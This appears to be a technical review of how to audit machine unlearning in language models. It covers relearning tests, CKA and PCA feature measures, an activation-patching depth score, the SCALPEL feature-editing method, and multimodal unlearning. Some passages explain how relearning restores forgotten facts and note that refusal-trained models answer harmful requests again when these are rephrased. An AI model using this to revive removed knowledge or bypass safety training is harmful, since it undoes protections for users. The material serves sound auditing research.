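When only a few layers change slightly, the first two terms dominate, but when many layers change, products such as $E_2E_1$ accumulate. As a rough illustration, if each of 32 layers multiplied its input by 1.01 instead of 1, the output would grow by 37%. At 1.1 per layer, it would be 21 times as large. Real networks rescale their activations between layers, which limits this growth. This explains why the damage becomes severe, but not why further training fails to repair it.

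Relearning itself may cause some of the failure. After six unlearning requests with the protected version of NPO at the high learning rate, Yi-6B still solved 32.2% of the GSM8K problems, but relearning reduced that to 1.6%. An auditor should therefore try several relearning rates before calling any forgetting irreversible.

### What recovered accuracy measures

A model with zero accuracy on ordinary text has lost much more than the forget set. In another Yi-6B experiment, gradient ascent over 100 requests reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero. The researchers then compared the three kinds of relearning data.

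| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | Forget set (%) | Retained text (%) | Unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on unrelated text cannot give the model the content of the forgotten abstracts, so the 65.7% must have another source. Part of it may be knowledge of those abstracts that survived unlearning. But a model can also use grammar and common words to predict many tokens in a text it was never trained on, and relearning on any text would restore that ability. Separating the two sources would require the forget accuracy of a model retrained without the abstracts, which this experiment doesn't include.

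Relearning on the forget set raises a different problem, because it teaches the model the forgotten text again. Some relearned models beat the original, and Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can improve a model's features. But the extra training on the forget set may explain the higher accuracy without any effect from unlearning. Giving the original model the same extra training would test this.

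### Features can separate two models with zero accuracy

To look inside the models, Xu and colleagues used four measures at each layer, together with a summary score:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the main direction in which activations vary before unlearning and the main direction afterwards.
- PCA shift is how far the average activation moves along the original main direction.
- CKA compares how the two models arrange the same inputs.
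- Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight, and estimates how sensitive the predictions are to that weight.
- Mean PCA distance combines the shifts along the original model's two main directions and averages them over the layers.

In two gradient ascent runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forget accuracy after unlearning was almost the same, but the mean PCA distance differed by a factor of 19. The run with a low learning rate had 0.1% forget accuracy and a distance of 1.79, and relearning restored accuracy to 73.2%. At twenty times that rate, forget accuracy was 0.0% and the distance was 33.85, and relearning raised accuracy to only 0.2%.

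Distances are not comparable across models. Yi-6B recovered almost completely from a distance of 31.66, close to the distance at which Llama did not recover. Qwen3-14B still had 75.2% forget accuracy at a distance of 25.88. An auditor can interpret a distance only by comparing it with distances from runs on the same model whose outcomes are known.

Accuracy can collapse while the features stay in place because some weights close to the output affect almost every prediction. For a small weight change $\delta$,

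$$\log p(y\mid x;\theta+\delta)\approx\log p(y\mid x;\theta)+\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\cdot\delta ,$$

so a small change has a large effect where the gradient is large. Suppose the right token leads every other token by 5 logits at every position. A change near the output that adds 6 to the score of "the" makes the model predict "the" everywhere. The features below that point are the same as before, so their CKA with the original is 1, and a correction just as small would restore every prediction.

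This fits the results at low learning rates, where CKA stayed near 1 in most layers. At high learning rates, CKA fell sharply in the deeper layers, and relearning didn't restore it. Rewording the questions, adding examples or compressing the weights did not restore a collapsed model, but further training did so almost completely. A test without further training can therefore miss that forgetting is reversible.

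### Putting the unlearned model's activations into the original

CKA is much less useful for checking whether a model has lost particular facts. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose the Unlearning Depth Score, which tests each layer for the fact itself:

1. Give the original model a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the answer's tokens.
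2. Run the retrained model on the same text. Copy its activations at one layer into the original model, at the positions that predict the answer, and record how far the log-probability falls. Call this drop $D^r_\ell$.
3. Repeat with the unlearned model's activations to get $D^u_\ell$.
4. Keep the layers where $D^r_\ell$ exceeds 0.05, and combine them:

$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_\ell D^r_\ell\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(D^u_\ell/D^r_\ell,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_\ell D^r_\ell}.$$

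The clip function replaces ratios below 0 with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. A score of 0 means the original model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations, and a score of 1 means it recovers no more than it would from the retrained model's activations.

This test copies activations in the opposite direction to the restoration test on image models, so it avoids that test's blind spot for head edits. A model with only its head edited scores 0, because its activations match the original's at every layer.

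In one example, a model was trained to prefer "I don't know" so that it would forget the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209. The logit lens, a simpler method that passes each layer's activations straight to the output layer, gave a score of 0.801, which would suggest that most of the fact was gone. Unlearning had probably changed how the middle layers encode the fact, so that the output layer could no longer read it directly but the original model's later layers still could.

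Lee, Kim and Jo tested 20 measures on 60 small Llama models, half trained on the forget-set facts and half not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups, their own measure scored 0.971, the best output measure 0.947 and CKA 0.648. They attribute CKA's weakness to unlearning, which can rearrange features without removing knowledge. That cannot explain this result, because none of the 60 models had gone through unlearning.

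A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups. The researchers also chose the best configuration of each of eight unlearning methods by combining forgetting, privacy and general ability. Only AltPO (0.816), which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, and UNDIAL (0.871) scored above 0.77. However, UNDIAL scored only 0.091 on membership inference, where 1 would match the retrained model.

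Another reason to interpret UNDIAL's high score cautiously is that damage to the activations, like deletion, makes the answer less likely, and clipping hides any drop larger than the retrained model's. A new probe might also find a fact that unlearning has re-encoded in a form the original model cannot read. The score is therefore better for detecting superficial forgetting than for proving deletion.

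When no retrained model exists, a tester can skip step 2 and average the drops from step 3. Across 150 unlearned models, the average gave almost the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the ranking alone cannot show whether even the best model has forgotten enough.

### Why a single fact is hard to find

A fact may account for very little of the variation in a model's activations. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, measured this in a Qwen model fine-tuned on TOFU. They found the three directions in which activations for retained and general text vary most, removed them from the activations for the forget set, and then found the three main directions of what was left. The variation along the first three directions was about 329 times as large as along the second three. Removing the first three necessarily reduces the variation along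 the second three, but the gap was far larger than for a random split of the data.

This would explain why CKA did poorly. If a model encoded a fact along one direction with 1/329 of the variance of a single background direction, deleting the fact would lower the model's CKA with the original model only to 0.999995.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has a similar blind spot because it learns its features by rebuilding activations as accurately as possible. Let $E_j$ be the variation due to concept $j$, and $C_j$ the share of it that the autoencoder captures. If the concepts are uncorrelated, the rebuilding error is

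$$\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j).$$

With a ratio of 329, capturing the whole target fact reduces the error no more than capturing another 0.3% of the background. The training objective therefore only weakly favors giving the fact its own feature.

SCALPEL, a method by Zehavi and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss. They rewrite the questions about each author in several ways while keeping names, dates and titles fixed. Training draws together the feature codes of tokens from texts about the same author and pushes them away from the codes of retained and general text. The method keeps separate features for what the texts have in common, so the remaining features can specialise in the author.

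SCALPEL then selects the features that are much more active on the author than on other text. While the model runs, it subtracts their contribution from the activations at the fourth layer from the end:

$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\sum_{q\in S}z_q(h)\,d_q ,$$

where $S$ is the set of selected features, $z_q$ the activity of feature $q$, $d_q$ its direction rescaled to the activations' units, and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit. An input that activates none of the selected features passes through unchanged. Subtracting features also worked better than replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, because the reconstruction error alone harmed performance on other text.

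SCALPEL substantially outperformed ordinary sparse autoencoders on TOFU with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It was competitive with Gradient Difference and RMU, which both change the weights. Gradient Difference combines gradient ascent with training on retained text, and RMU pushes forget-set activations towards a random direction.

SCALPEL leaves the model's weights unchanged, and Zehavi and colleagues do not claim that it deletes anything from them. Like ERASE, it offers protection only when the service running the model keeps the weights private.

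### The order of training affects what else is forgotten

Two models that learn the same facts from the same data can still forget them to different depths. Yu and colleagues trained models on two wordings of an unsafe answer and on refusals, in six different orders. Unlearning one wording also suppressed the other in two of the orders, both of which had the model learn the targeted wording first. The difference appeared after five rounds of unlearning and was clear after ten.

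The first stage may teach the model to comply with these prompts, while the later stages mostly adjust the wording. Reversing the first stage would then weaken both answers. But the pattern could easily be a coincidence, since two different orders picked at random from the six have a 60% chance of sharing at least one response in the same position. The result also comes from a single small model.

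The model's behaviour before unlearning may not reveal the difference. In the larger experiments that accompany their impossibility result for retrain equivalence, Yu and colleagues found Llama models that made almost identical predictions before unlearning and diverged during it. These measurements all concern outputs. Copying activations from each model into the same original model would show whether the order of training also changes how much of the answer remains inside the model.

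### Unchanged image features do not keep a behaviour alive

A model can also stop a behaviour even though some of its features have not changed. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. They raised the loss on harmful answers, trained the models to refuse instead, and kept behaviour on ordinary inputs close to that of the original models.

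After unlearning with text alone, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful responses to only 0.4% of harmful images. Unlearning with images transferred less well to text, and the model still gave harmful responses to 13.9% of text requests. Concentrating the updates on the parts of the network that most influence transfer reduced that figure to 1.4%.

The design of LLaVA suggests why unlearning on text also changed the model's responses to images. A vision encoder turns an image into features, and a small network converts them into inputs for the same language model that reads text. Training on text alone gives the vision encoder no gradient, so its image features stay the same, but the language model learns to respond to them differently. Comparing the vision encoder before and after unlearning would show no change, even though the behaviour had almost disappeared on ordinary images.

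A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it. Refusal training rewards a change in the answer, and Balaji and colleagues found that much of the harmful behaviour returned when they presented the same requests in another form. How well unlearning carries over also depends on where a model combines images and text, so a tester should compare features after that point as well as in the vision encoder.
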